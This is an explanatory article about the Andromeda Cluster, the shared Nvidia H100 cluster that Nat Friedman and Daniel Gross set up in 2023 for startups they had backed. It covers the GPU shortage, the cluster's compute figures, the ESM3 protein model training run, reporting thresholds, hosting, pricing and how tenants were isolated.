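# The Andromeda Cluster: Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's shared GPU cluster for startups

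## The 2023 GPU shortage and the launch of the cluster

The Andromeda Cluster is a group of Nvidia H100 chips that the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up in June 2023 for startups they had backed. It began with 2,512 chips. H100s were then so scarce that even startups with money could wait months to rent any. Friedman and Gross secured a large block at once and shared it among the startups. The project later became its own company, Andromeda AI, which was valued at $1.5 billion in 2026.

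### Chips, clusters and clouds

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Nvidia became known for its video game GPUs, but GPUs also suit the models behind systems such as ChatGPT, which consist mostly of multiplications that can be done in parallel. The H100 was Nvidia's fastest GPU for data centres in 2023. In *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a market survey that relies heavily on unnamed cloud executives and engineers, Clay Pascal wrote that it was about 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, at training a model and about 3.5 times as fast at running one. Most buyers bought H100s in servers of eight, at $300,000 to $380,000 per server.

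A cluster is a set of such servers joined by a network fast enough for all the GPUs to work on one job. The network matters nearly as much as the chips. One executive told Pascal that every customer training a model across several servers asked for InfiniBand, an expensive high-speed connection.

Training a model means passing huge amounts of text or images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the output improves. For a large language model, that takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together for days or weeks. Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, takes far fewer chips at a time, but a company needs them for as long as it has customers. Another of Pascal's executives estimated that the popular open models of that summer, which had 40 to 70 billion parameters, needed two A100s for inference. A startup that trains its own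 models therefore needs many GPUs for a short time and may have little use for them the following month.

Few startups bought their own GPUs, because a data centre takes money, time and expertise. They usually rented them from cloud providers, which run the machines and sell access over the internet. Some used the big general providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), while others used smaller firms that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which the industry now calls neoclouds.

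### The shortage

By April 2023 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting customers' access to GPUs, according to IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023). In August a New York Times report, republished by the Deccan Herald, described waiting lists of almost a year in some cases. George Sivulka, who ran the software company Hebbia, had been used to getting more servers from his cloud provider when he asked. Now his contacts ignored him or put him on a four-month waiting list, and his engineers had set up a machine with weaker GPUs in an office closet. Jean Paoli of Docugami, a document-analysis startup, eventually got computing time from a federal science programme.

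Demand had jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and supply could not catch up quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the H100, had limited capacity for an advanced packaging step the chip requires. Pascal estimated that each H100 took about six months to make. The newsletter item *GPU Shortage Intensifies* reported that TSMC expected to double its packaging capacity only by the end of 2024, and listed second-hand H100s on eBay at $40,000 to $51,000, against an original price of around $33,000. In AFP's *AI chip crunch*, from late September, the head of an AI infrastructure supplier expected new orders to arrive in the middle or towards the end of 2024.

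Large buyers were short of chips too, and Microsoft rationed GPUs among its own teams. But large buyers still got chips first, as much because of finance as size. Erin Price-Wright, a partner at the venture firm Index Ventures, said in TechCrunch's *How Index Ventures jumped to the front of the AI GPU line* (2023) that big companies had already claimed more than 95% of GPU capacity by committing to large purchases in advance. She considered cost a smaller problem for startups than access. According to Pascal, Nvidia also looked at who would end up using the chips, and preferred well-known names and startups with strong pedigrees.

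Evan Conrad, who sells GPU time, explained the cloud companies' side in Latent Space's *SF Compute* (2025). A GPU cloud borrows heavily to buy hardware that loses value. Lenders charge it less interest if its customers have signed multi-year contracts and are unlikely to default. It can borrow against a contract with Microsoft much more easily than against one with a startup that has just raised $30 million and has no revenue.

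Cloud providers asked for long commitments. Pascal found new model-building startups signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, later recalled startups committing for three or four years without knowing whether they would last that long. Chernin has a commercial interest in GPU sales, and his remarks come from a panel that The Information wrote up as sponsored content, but the contract lengths match Pascal's. According to *Bay Bridge*, a later sales page from San Francisco Compute Company, other providers required at least a year's commitment for 1,024 H100s, at about $25 million, while San Francisco Compute offered one month for about $2.5 million. That works out at roughly $2.80 per GPU per hour on the one-year contract and $3.40 on the one-month contract. The monthly contract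 has a higher hourly rate, but it saves $22.5 million for a startup that needs only one training run.

Startups were seeking GPUs at very different scales. In June 2023 Inflection AI, a startup in Palo Alto, announced that it had acquired 22,000 H100s and raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told the Times that at least 95% of the money would go on GPUs. Not all the chips were running yet, but he told Pascal that they would be by December. That same month Eric Jonas left a teaching post at the University of Chicago to start a drug-discovery company. He needed 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, or 384 GPU-hours, which Inflection's full order could supply in about a minute. He was asking friends at equipment vendors and trading firms whether they had any GPUs to spare.

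Stories like these are good evidence that GPUs were hard to get in the summer of 2023, and the waiting times people gave, from a few months to a year, broadly agree. But they are a poor guide to how much harm the shortage did, because reporters looked for founders in difficulty and quoted investors and GPU sellers who were offering remedies. The press accounts don't establish how many startups failed for lack of chips or gave up on a model they could otherwise have trained.

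Some people in the industry doubted that "shortage" was the right word. Gennady Pekhimenko, head of CentML, which sold help with using chips efficiently, told The Information that founders had enough chips but used them badly. Other founders recommended smaller models on older GPUs, and one maker of shop-security software ran its system on Apple's Mac Mini. Nvidia executive Charlie Boyle also played down the idea of a shortage, saying that cloud providers had already sold much of their H100 capacity in advance. Price-Wright said something similar, but the distinction made no practical difference to a startup still waiting for GPUs.

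The GPU shortage eased for a time, then returned. According to Latent Space, rental prices had swung between $1 and $8 an hour by 2025. In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that his researchers could not get enough GPUs either.

### Pooling the chips

If a cloud provider rents GPUs only for a year or more and a startup needs them for a week, a third party can sign the long contract and divide up the time. Two groups besides Friedman and Gross tried versions of this in the summer of 2023.

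In August, Index Ventures arranged for Oracle to run a cluster of H100s and A100s for Index's youngest portfolio companies. Index made the advance commitment and paid the bill, so the startups paid nothing. Price-Wright told TechCrunch that Index was not buying any chips outright, although the Times had described venture firms as doing so for their companies. She declined to give the terms of the Oracle deal. Very young companies often do not know how many GPUs they will need, so Index meant the arrangement as a head start before each moved to its own cloud contract. Oracle got an early introduction to possible customers. Two companies were about to start using the programme when the Times wrote about it.

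Conrad and Alex Gajewski, who had no fund behind them, founded the San Francisco Compute Group to rent GPUs in small amounts to anyone doing research or starting a company. They announced it on 31 July on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. *Show HN* (flaque, 2023) offered time on 512 H100s at under $2 per GPU-hour, with no need to pay for a year upfront. Its example was a customer renting 128 H100s for a week, which would cost at most $43,000 at the advertised price. A cluster of 512 could fit about 200 such jobs a year if customers were willing to take turns.

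The founders argued that researchers at the big laboratories could already draw on a large shared cluster when they needed it, while a startup had to rent a small cluster for a long time and try to keep it busy. They put the cost of training the image generator Stable Diffusion at about $100,000, and complained that no cloud would sell that much computing over a couple of weeks, so a startup had to raise twenty times as much to pay for a whole year.

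Friedman and Gross's own cluster was still a plan. They told the Times that a vendor had promised them access in about a month, but they would not name the vendor for fear of losing the chips to another buyer. They hoped to borrow $25 million against the GPUs. Hundreds of founders, graduate students and research groups wrote to them after the announcement, which suggests there was demand, though sending a message takes little effort.

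### Friedman, Gross and the June launch

Friedman and Gross had acted before either of them, and on a larger scale. Friedman was chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, from 2018 to 2021. Gross sold a search startup to Apple in 2013, worked on machine learning there, and later became a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. They began investing heavily in AI in 2021 and worked together through a venture firm, NFDG, from which they stepped back when they joined Meta in 2025. They also ran AI Grant, a programme that takes in young AI companies in batches and gives each $250,000. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* reports funding of $10 million for batches of companies, and lists the video generator Pika, the search company Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor among the participants.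 Conrad belonged to the same small circle and, by his own résumé, ran AI Grant's first batch in 2023, the year he co-founded San Francisco Compute.

Judging by press coverage, Friedman and Gross announced the Andromeda Cluster on 13 June 2023. The Indian edition of Business Insider's *Nvidia GPUs are so hard to get* (2023) is timestamped 2:42 a.m. on 14 June, which was still the afternoon of the 13th in California. With 2,512 H100s, the cluster was about five times the size of the one Conrad and Gajewski announced in July and about a ninth the size of Inflection's order. Business Insider wrote that Friedman and Gross had purchased the chips, though readers elsewhere suspected a lease. The chip company Cerebras had unveiled a different machine called Andromeda in November 2022. Cerebras (2022) and Reuters' *Silicon Valley chip startup Cerebras unveils AI supercomputer* described it as a supercomputer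 made of 16 of the company's own CS-2 systems at a cost of less than $35 million.

Friedman and Gross wrote on the launch page, which Hacker News users quoted that day, that the cluster was "For use by startup investments of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross". The next line read "Reach out if you want access", and at least one reader could not tell whether outsiders could apply. Another suggested that anyone could fill in the form and agree to take the pair's investment. Later descriptions differ slightly on who the cluster was for. *Andromeda*, by the industry analysts Nanos, Nishball and Patel, limits it to recipients of AI Grant, whereas Upstarts Media reports only that many of the first users came from that programme. The wider reading, that it was for any company in which the two had invested, is safer because the launch page is the earliest source and comes from the owners.

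According to Upstarts Media, Andromeda's pitch was that it would secure computing power upfront and portion it out as startups needed it. That would let startups avoid a multi-year commitment to a big cloud and the risk of a larger customer pushing them back in line at a neocloud.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tweeted approvingly that individual investors were "doing more to support compute-intensive startups than most governments". On Hacker News, several people congratulated the pair. One recalled that AI Grant had offered about a hundredth of its current sum in 2018, when sceptics suspected a plot to steal founders' ideas. Others said the cluster looked like a good way to get deal flow, meaning a steady supply of startups to invest in. "And to support startups we invest in who need GPUs!" replied a commenter who was evidently one of the two investors.

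In an ordinary year, a founder can buy computing power with any investor's money. In June 2023, the GPU shortage meant that money was no longer enough, so an investor who could provide H100s had something to offer that a rival with more money might not.

Technically minded readers asked which data centre housed the machines and who would fix them if they broke down during a training run. Some made fun of the page for listing the GPUs' total mass, 3,291 kilograms, and proposed ranking supercomputers by the kilogram. A more serious complaint was about the advertised speed of 10 exaflops, since that figure depends on the precision of each calculation.

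## Computing capacity: the published figures and one documented training run

The launch page listed 2,512 H100s, 10 exaflops, 3,291 kilograms of GPUs, and about 10 days to train LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in February 2023. The last three figures depend on the number of GPUs, which would exactly fill 314 of the usual eight-GPU servers. The mass works out to 1.31 kilograms per GPU, excluding the chassis and racks. The figures are consistent with one another, but none was measured on the finished cluster.

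### What "10 exaflops" means

A machine rated at 10 exaflops can in theory do 10^19 arithmetic operations a second. The rating depends on how many bits the machine uses for each number. Physicists and climate modellers mostly calculate with 64 bits (FP64), since small rounding errors can add up over a long simulation. Training neural networks requires less precision, so developers usually use 16 bits, often in a format called BF16, and sometimes do part of the work with 8 (FP8). A chip processes shorter numbers much faster, so Nvidia lists a separate top speed for each format.

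Many of the listed speeds also assume sparsity. The H100 can skip half the multiplications in a calculation if two of every four parameters are zero. Developers can prune a finished model into that pattern, but they generally train with all the parameters in use, which engineers call dense training. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's guide to the chip, the speeds that assume sparsity halve without it. Multiplying by 2,512 gives these peaks for the whole cluster:

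| Number format | One H100 (teraflops) | 2,512 H100s (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 9.9 |
| FP8 dense | 1,979 | 5.0 |
| BF16 with sparsity | 1,979 | 5.0 |
| BF16 dense | 990 | 2.5 |
| FP64, using the chip's matrix units | 67 | 0.17 |
| FP64, ordinary | 34 | 0.09 |

The advertised 10 exaflops is the figure in the top row of the table. It matches the SXM version of the H100, which goes into the eight-GPU servers; the slower PCIe version would have given 7.6 exaflops. The total at single precision (32 bits), which one early reader assumed the figure meant, would have been only 0.17 exaflops. The dense BF16 row is more useful for someone training a model, and its figure is a quarter of the advertised one.

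Nvidia rates its own machines the same way. Its Eos supercomputer has 4,608 H100s and is rated at 18.4 exaflops in FP8, according to a company release that T0@st reposted on TechPowerUp as *NVIDIA Unveils "Eos" to Public*. That is about 4 petaflops per chip, almost exactly the same as Andromeda's figure.

These ratings aren't comparable with the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, which uses measured FP64 speed in solving a large set of equations. Europe's JUPITER passed one exaflop on that test in 2025. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, notes that the run lasted two hours and seven minutes and apparently needed all 5,884 of the machine's nodes, which is unlikely in everyday work. Andromeda's theoretical FP64 peak was about a sixth of the speed JUPITER achieved, even though its published rating is ten times JUPITER's TOP500 result.

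### Training LLaMA in 10 days

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that run the model forward. The other four go into working out how each parameter should change. Meta trained LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the total is:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

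To train LLaMA in 10 days, the cluster would have to sustain 6.3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 25% utilisation of its dense BF16 peak. Real runs fall well short of 100% because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. A well-tuned run on H100s can reach about 40%, which would finish in a little over six days, so the launch page's 10-day estimate was conservative.

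A real training run from the same months took far longer. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap trained a protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, with about 6 × 10^23 operations, only a tenth more than LLaMA. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the run used 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At the rate implied by its launch page, Andromeda would have needed 11 days. Andromeda had more than three times as many chips, each about 2.3 times as fast by Pascal's estimate, but that would shorten the run only to about 22 days, and the rest of the difference is efficiency. Training LLaMA in ten days was therefore plausible if a team kept the machines running smoothly, but the hardware alone did not guarantee it.

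### Why the network matters

Moving data between chips takes up much of the lost time. At two bytes per parameter, LLaMA 65B takes up 130 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the GPUs must split the model and exchange data as they calculate. Groups of GPUs also train on different text and must combine their parameter updates after each step before continuing, so one slow connection can delay the whole job.

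Inside a server, the eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which Nvidia rates at 900 gigabytes a second. Traffic between Andromeda's servers went over InfiniBand. Nvidia's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* identifies it as the Quantum-2 generation, which carries up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second on Eos. That is much slower than NVLink but fast enough for hundreds of servers to train one model. On an ordinary office network, the 314 servers could still have run separate small jobs, but they would have spent most of a large shared job waiting for data.

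### ESM3

The best-documented run on the cluster produced ESM3, a protein model that the startup EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. The company's founders had worked on earlier versions of the model at Meta. According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*, they started the company in July 2023, and Friedman and Gross co-led its $142 million seed round, so it was the kind of company the cluster was meant for.

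The link to Andromeda depends on Nvidia's statement. EvolutionaryScale's own announcement, *ESM3*, mentions only "one of the highest throughput GPU clusters in the world". Nvidia had invested in EvolutionaryScale and wanted to promote its chips, but it had little reason to name the wrong cluster. Nvidia also mentions H100s, which rules out the Cerebras machine called Andromeda.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. ESM3 models a protein's sequence, structure and function together. The developers trained it by hiding parts of each protein's description and having it predict what was missing. A biologist can then supply a few known features of a protein and use the model to predict the rest.

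*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rives and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes three sizes of model. The largest has 98.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. Training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly what the six-operations rule predicts and about twice as many as LLaMA 65B took.

That amounts to about 750,000 GPU-hours at 40% of the dense BF16 peak, or 12 to 13 days on 2,512 H100s. It would take about 20 days at the 25% implied by the launch page. These durations are illustrative because the team mixed FP8, BF16 and 32-bit numbers, it is unclear how many GPUs it used, and the cluster had grown since its launch.

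The batch size suggests an upper limit on the number of GPUs. Each of the 430,000 training steps used 4,194,304 tokens, or 2,048 sequences of the maximum length. If every GPU handled at least one full-length sequence, the run could have used no more than 2,048 GPUs and would have taken at least 15 days at 40% utilisation. At that speed, the GPUs would have had to complete a step and pool their results about every three seconds. On 512 GPUs, a smaller share of the cluster, the same run would have taken two months.

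The extra computing improved the model. In one test, Hayes and colleagues gave it the positions of a few amino acids that sit close together in space but far apart in the chain, and asked it to design a whole protein around them. After further tuning, the smallest model solved 19% of the 46 cases within 128 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model 37% and the largest 66%. RFDiffusion, a specialist design program, solved 48%. Software judged these designs by their predicted shapes, so the test does not show how many would work in a laboratory.

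The company tested its best-known result, a new green fluorescent protein, in a laboratory. Green fluorescent protein, originally found in jellyfish, lets biologists see where other proteins are inside a living cell. The team gave ESM3 the identities of 7 amino acids and the positions of 16 around the light-emitting core of a known version, then had the model design the rest. The team made and tested 96 of the designs. Several glowed, including one unlike any known protein but 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that one, ESM3 produced another 96 candidates. The brightest, which the team named esmGFP, was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. Its sequence is only 58% identical to that of its closest known relative, differing at 96 positions.

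EvolutionaryScale equated this with more than 500 million years of evolution. It estimated how long natural fluorescent proteins take to diverge that much, so the figure measures the distance between two sequences, not evolution that the computer simulated. The design came from the 7-billion-parameter model, which needed only 2.47 × 10^22 operations to train. At 40% utilisation, the original Andromeda could have done that in seven hours. The esmGFP result is good evidence that the ESM3 method works, but it does little to show that the method needed a cluster of 2,512 H100s.

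Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, has continued work on the ESM models and now hosts the *ESM3* announcement. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released newer open models that design proteins to bind to chosen targets, with designs that worked in laboratory experiments.

### The US reporting thresholds

When ESM3 came out, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models that used "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, according to the text quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

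The order also covered computing clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second, for machines in one data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Andromeda's connections were fast enough, but even its advertised 10 exaflops was only a tenth of the computing threshold. Reaching that threshold would have taken about 25,000 H100s on the FP8 rating with sparsity, or 100,000 on dense BF16, so Inflection's 22,000 would also have fallen short.

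A cluster below the hardware threshold could still train a model above the biological one. At 40% utilisation, Andromeda's original 2,512 GPUs could do 10^23 operations in about 28 hours, but 10^26 would have taken more than three years. Training the largest ESM3 model took roughly ten times the biological threshold, while training the model used to design esmGFP took about a quarter of it.

xTrimoPGLM-100B had passed the rule's threshold for biological models before ESM3 did, exceeding it by a factor of six. Epoch AI also noticed that the rule would not cover a general language model trained on every known protein sequence if the model stayed below the 10^26 threshold, because proteins would make up only a small part of its training data.

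Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their cybersecurity and safety testing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they never had to perform any specific evaluation. It is unclear whether EvolutionaryScale reported the run. In its announcement, the company promised to keep people in government informed but did not mention the order or a filing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

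European rules may not reach ESM3 either. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier, yet largely escapes the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, and proteins are not a human language. The paper focuses on the small version that anyone can download, but wrongly gives it the largest version's computing total. The correct figure is 2.7 × 10^21 operations, according to Hayes and colleagues' table, so the downloadable model falls below the computing threshold as well.

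### Compared with newer clusters

The largest AI companies now train on far bigger clusters. By 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI planned to expand its Colossus cluster in Memphis to 200,000 H100-generation GPUs, according to Lockwood, which is 80 times Andromeda's original size. Because the plan predates 2026, that figure probably understates the size of this year's largest clusters.

The launch page's method would rate 200,000 such chips at about 790 exaflops, nearly eight times the old US threshold for clusters. At the launch page's rate, they could train LLaMA 65B in three hours if they ran as efficiently as a smaller cluster. At 40% utilisation, they could train the largest ESM3 model in under four hours and do 10^26 operations in about 15 days. In practice, a run across so many chips loses more time to communication and breakdowns than a run on a smaller cluster.

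The H100 is also now an older chip. Nvidia, citing April 2026 benchmarks by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of running one large open model at about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on its newer B200, although the two tests used different software.

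## Hosting, price and access: what reporters, analysts and users describe

Friedman and Gross launched the cluster without naming the company that would house it. Later reports suggest that it uses leased machines, some of them from CoreWeave, but the host of the first 2,512 chips is still unconfirmed.

### Who owned the machines

On launch day, Hacker News users guessed that the host was Microsoft's Azure cloud or Lambda. The Azure guess was mostly a hunch about who could have two thousand H100s to spare. There was slightly more evidence for Lambda. One commenter noticed that the specifications, including the network connections, closely matched a system in a Lambda tweet. Another had received an email from Lambda the week before about its last 6,000 H100s, and a new one that day gave the number as 4,000. The emails are weak evidence because other customers could have bought those 2,000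 chips, and Andromeda had more than that, at 2,512. A third user suspected that Friedman and Gross owned the hardware because they had listed its weight, but anyone could calculate that from the weight of one GPU.

CoreWeave now looks more likely than either. Upstarts Media reported in 2026 that Andromeda leased capacity from CoreWeave and "lots of other providers". Friedman and Gross also owned part of CoreWeave. They joined Nvidia and the asset manager Magnetar in a funding round announced on 20 April, less than eight weeks before Andromeda's launch, according to a company press release published by AIwire, *CoreWeave Raises $221M Series B to Expand Specialized Cloud Infrastructure* (2023). Tan (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *CoreWeave backed by Fidelity and Jane Street at $7 billion valuation*, that they took part in another share sale in December.

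CoreWeave may have hosted the first cluster or joined later. Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, said that autumn he was sure Friedman and Gross got "good demand" from founders because of "that deal with CoreWeave". This could mean a hosting deal, but Smith (2023), in *The new VC USP*, quotes him just after describing the pair as CoreWeave shareholders, so he may have meant the shares. The Upstarts Media report doesn't settle the matter either, since it covers almost three years in which Andromeda went from one cluster to dozens.

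If CoreWeave hosted the cluster, Friedman and Gross also stood to gain from the rent it received because they were CoreWeave shareholders. The size of their stake is not public.

Business Insider's report of a purchase does not entirely conflict with leasing, because an investor can buy chips and pay a cloud company to run them. NexGen Cloud in London offered venture firms that arrangement in 2023. Its chief executive told Smith it was as if the investors were buying a hotel and NexGen would help them rent out the rooms.

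### More than $100 million

NFDG committed more than $100 million upfront and had more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024, according to a Forbes report cited by Upstarts Media. That is about 60% more than at launch. Sumability's *Tech investors build discounted GPU supercomputers to support AI startups*, an automated summary that appears to condense the same Forbes article, describes a single supercomputer of that size. Upstarts Media calls the GPUs a "stockpile", which is a safer description because the later ones may have come from other providers. If they did, they were probably in other buildings, and a startup could not easily have used all 4,000 to train one model.

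The $100 million could have gone toward buying or leasing. At the server prices Pascal collected in 2023, the original 314 servers would have cost $94 million to $119 million, not including the network and the building. Buying 4,000 GPUs would have cost at least $150 million. Leasing 4,000 for a year would have cost about $98 million at $2.80 per GPU-hour, the rate San Francisco Compute said its competitors charged for long contracts. A Hacker News commenter said that Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had put the cost of the original cluster at $4 million a month. At that rate, about $2.20 per GPU-hour, $100 million would have paid for two years.

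Under a lease, Friedman and Gross did not have to build a data centre, and the provider bore the loss in value as the hardware aged and newer chips came out. They still had to pay for hours that nobody used. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, leaving all 2,512 GPUs idle would have cost about $170,000 a day, and leaving a tenth of them idle for a year would have cost about $6 million.

Conrad's company began with this problem on a smaller scale. He told Latent Space that he and Gajewski had needed a cluster for one month to train a music model, but every provider insisted on a year. They signed for the year, planning to sublet the other eleven months. They owed about $500,000 every 30 days, roughly what they had in the bank, so one month without enough customers would have bankrupted them.

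Friedman and Gross could survive a month without renters and could borrow more easily than a startup. Conrad and his hosts explained on the podcast that a startup can rarely get a $50 million loan for hardware, but an investor with an existing fund, or enough personal wealth to guarantee the debt, often can. The investor then bears the risk that the startups won't pay. This arrangement also suited providers such as CoreWeave, which by Conrad's account mostly ignored small customers.

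### What startups paid

Friedman and Gross do not appear to have published a price list. Sumability describes the rent as "near cost", a phrase to treat with some caution because the same summary calls both men founders of GitHub, which neither was. But Upstarts Media broadly supports it, reporting that Andromeda made "a small spread" between what it paid and what it charged. It also reports that the business has been profitable since it started, so the rent evidently covered the leases and the staff.

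In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, an analysis of the GPU rental business, Patel and Nishball (2024) list Andromeda among clusters that venture firms set up for their portfolio companies. They describe a different arrangement, in which such firms can charge well below other neoclouds "in exchange for equity", but give no terms for Andromeda in particular. A startup may have received computing time as part of an investment, or paid a low rent because Friedman and Gross already owned part of the company.

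Even at full market rates, sharing a long contract can save a startup a great deal. Take the prices from San Francisco Compute Company for 1,024 H100s, $25 million for a year elsewhere or $2.5 million for one month from its own cluster. The year has the lower hourly rate, but it saves money only if the startup uses the chips for most of that time:

| Months of use | Year's contract | Renting by the month | Year's contract, per GPU-hour used |
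|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $2.5 million | $33.90 |
| 3 | $25 million | $7.5 million | $11.30 |
| 6 | $25 million | $15 million | $5.65 |
| 10 | $25 million | $25 million | $3.40 |
| 12 | $25 million | $30 million | $2.80 |

The two options cost the same at ten months of use. A startup that serves customers around the clock will use more than that and should sign for the year, but one that trains a model for a month and then spends three months studying the results will use less.

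Suppose an investor signs the year's contract and twelve startups take a month each. Each pays $2.1 million, less than the $2.5 million it would pay San Francisco Compute and a twelfth of what it would pay alone. With only ten startups, the share rises to $2.5 million and the saving over monthly rental disappears. With six, either the share rises to $4.2 million or the investor absorbs the loss. Sharing at cost therefore works best when there is a queue, as there was in 2023, but the last startup in it has to wait until December.

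### Getting time on the cluster

Only companies that Friedman and Gross had invested in could use the cluster. Judging by the publicly named users, these investments seem to have gone beyond AI Grant's $250,000 cheques. EvolutionaryScale, which trained ESM3 on the cluster, had raised $142 million. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, an AI Grant cheque would have paid for 512 H100s for about a week, so a startup with no other funding could run experiments but not a long training job.

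It is less clear what happened after a founder filled in the request form on the launch page. According to Upstarts Media, startups often needed the chips in short bursts around a training run. Patel and Nishball give 512 or 1,000 GPUs as typical block sizes for investors' clusters. The original Andromeda could have run four 512-GPU jobs at once, or two 1,000-GPU jobs, with some chips left over for smaller work.

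Because there were so few large slots, the order in which startups got them mattered. Friedman and Gross seem never to have published a rule for this, whether first come, first served, a fixed quota per company or priority for the most promising model. Charging near cost would have made the choice harder, because a low price deters few startups from joining the queue. The two investors and their staff presumably made the decisions.

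The first cluster "filled almost instantly", according to Andromeda's company profile on the recruitment site Built In. Hersh Desai, who now leads investments at NFDG, and his colleagues then looked for more capacity by phoning telecoms firms, cryptocurrency miners and hardware makers such as Dell and HPE. The telecoms firms and miners were plausible suppliers because they already had buildings with plenty of power and cooling. Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours* still lists telecoms and crypto data centres among the places where the company finds unused capacity.

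Upstarts Media reports that by the autumn of 2023 the work resembled a 1980s trading desk, with staff calling out bids and offers for computing time. On the Friday before Thanksgiving, Gross called Wil Moushey, a former consultant whose own startup had recently closed, offered him the job of running Andromeda and asked for an answer by Monday. Moushey joined a remote team of four. He later said that people were wrong to believe there was no capacity available. He has an interest in saying so, because his business depends on finding capacity, but the growth to 4,000 GPUs during a shortage is some evidence that he is right.

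Upstarts Media names two users, the video generation company Pika and the speech generation company ElevenLabs. Both were fast-growing companies in the NFDG portfolio. There is no public information on how many GPUs they used, for how long or for which models, so neither is as clear an example as ESM3 of what the cluster made possible.

### Several startups on one set of machines

On launch day, some readers asked who would fix the servers during a training run, and later accounts provide a partial answer. Nanos and colleagues describe Andromeda as a "fractional SRE", a site reliability engineer whom several startups share. An anonymous founder told Upstarts Media that Andromeda served as an "excellent engineering team" and gave better support than a large cloud.

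A user told Nanos and colleagues that Andromeda installs its own software on the clusters it rents, usually Slurm running on Kubernetes. Slurm, a scheduler that comes from scientific supercomputing, holds each job in a queue until the number of GPUs the researcher requested is free. Kubernetes, originally a Google project, starts programs across many servers and restarts them elsewhere when a server fails. Using the same two layers lets a startup work in much the same way on machines from different providers.

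Andromeda separated its customers with what the analysts call "light namespace isolation". A namespace is a labelled section of a Kubernetes cluster. The operator can cap how many GPUs each section uses and stop one startup's staff from opening another's jobs. But the startups still share the cluster's control software, and often the network, so a wrong permission setting or a flaw in that software could expose one company's training data or finished model to another.

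Nanos and colleagues write, "It seems that the NFDG portfolio companies trust each other." Sharing investors probably helped, although startups that share them can still become competitors. The analysts wrote this after Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025, and they listed Andromeda among services they could not verify, so the arrangement in 2023 may have been different.

CoreWeave goes further by putting an extra Nvidia processor, called a BlueField, in every server to handle private networks and encryption separately from the main processor, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds. *ClusterMAX 2.0* argues that even a customer with a whole data centre to itself needs internal barriers, because its interns, consultants and outside collaborators come and go. But Patel and Nishball advise new GPU clouds to leave out the BlueField processors, since each costs more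 than an additional 54-core main processor.

Startups can also slow one another down, even when they can't see each other's data, which engineers call the noisy neighbour problem. It happens when two companies' training jobs send updates over the same network links and the traffic backs up. Patel and Nishball warn that the usual network tests miss the problem because it appears only when several real jobs run together.

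Careful wiring reduces the problem. In Nvidia's standard design, the first GPU in each of 32 servers connects to one switch, the second GPU in each to another, and so on for all eight. A job's eight streams of traffic then stay on separate switches, and a job that fits within those 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, mostly stays off the links to the rest of the cluster. Connecting every GPU in a rack to the same switch instead saves about 35% of the cost of the InfiniBand network but causes more congestion. It isn't clear which layout Andromeda's first host used. A scheduler can also help by giving each startup whole groups of 256 GPUs. The original cluster could have held nine such groups.

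### Finding deals

Critics on Hacker News called the cluster a way to get deal flow, and they were at least partly right, because a founder outside the portfolio had to accept Friedman and Gross as investors before using it. Benaich, another investor, thought the CoreWeave deal brought the pair demand from founders. When the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz later gathered its own GPUs, Kate Clark, in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs*, called them a new tool for winning deals.

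San Francisco Compute's prices give a rough idea of how strong an incentive this was. Renting 512 H100s for a month at $2.80 per GPU-hour instead of $3.40 saves about $220,000, nearly as much as an AI Grant cheque. Avoiding a year's contract matters far more. At the lower rate, a month would cost about $1 million and a year $12.5 million, so a startup with $5 million in the bank could not train the model if it had to commit to a full year.

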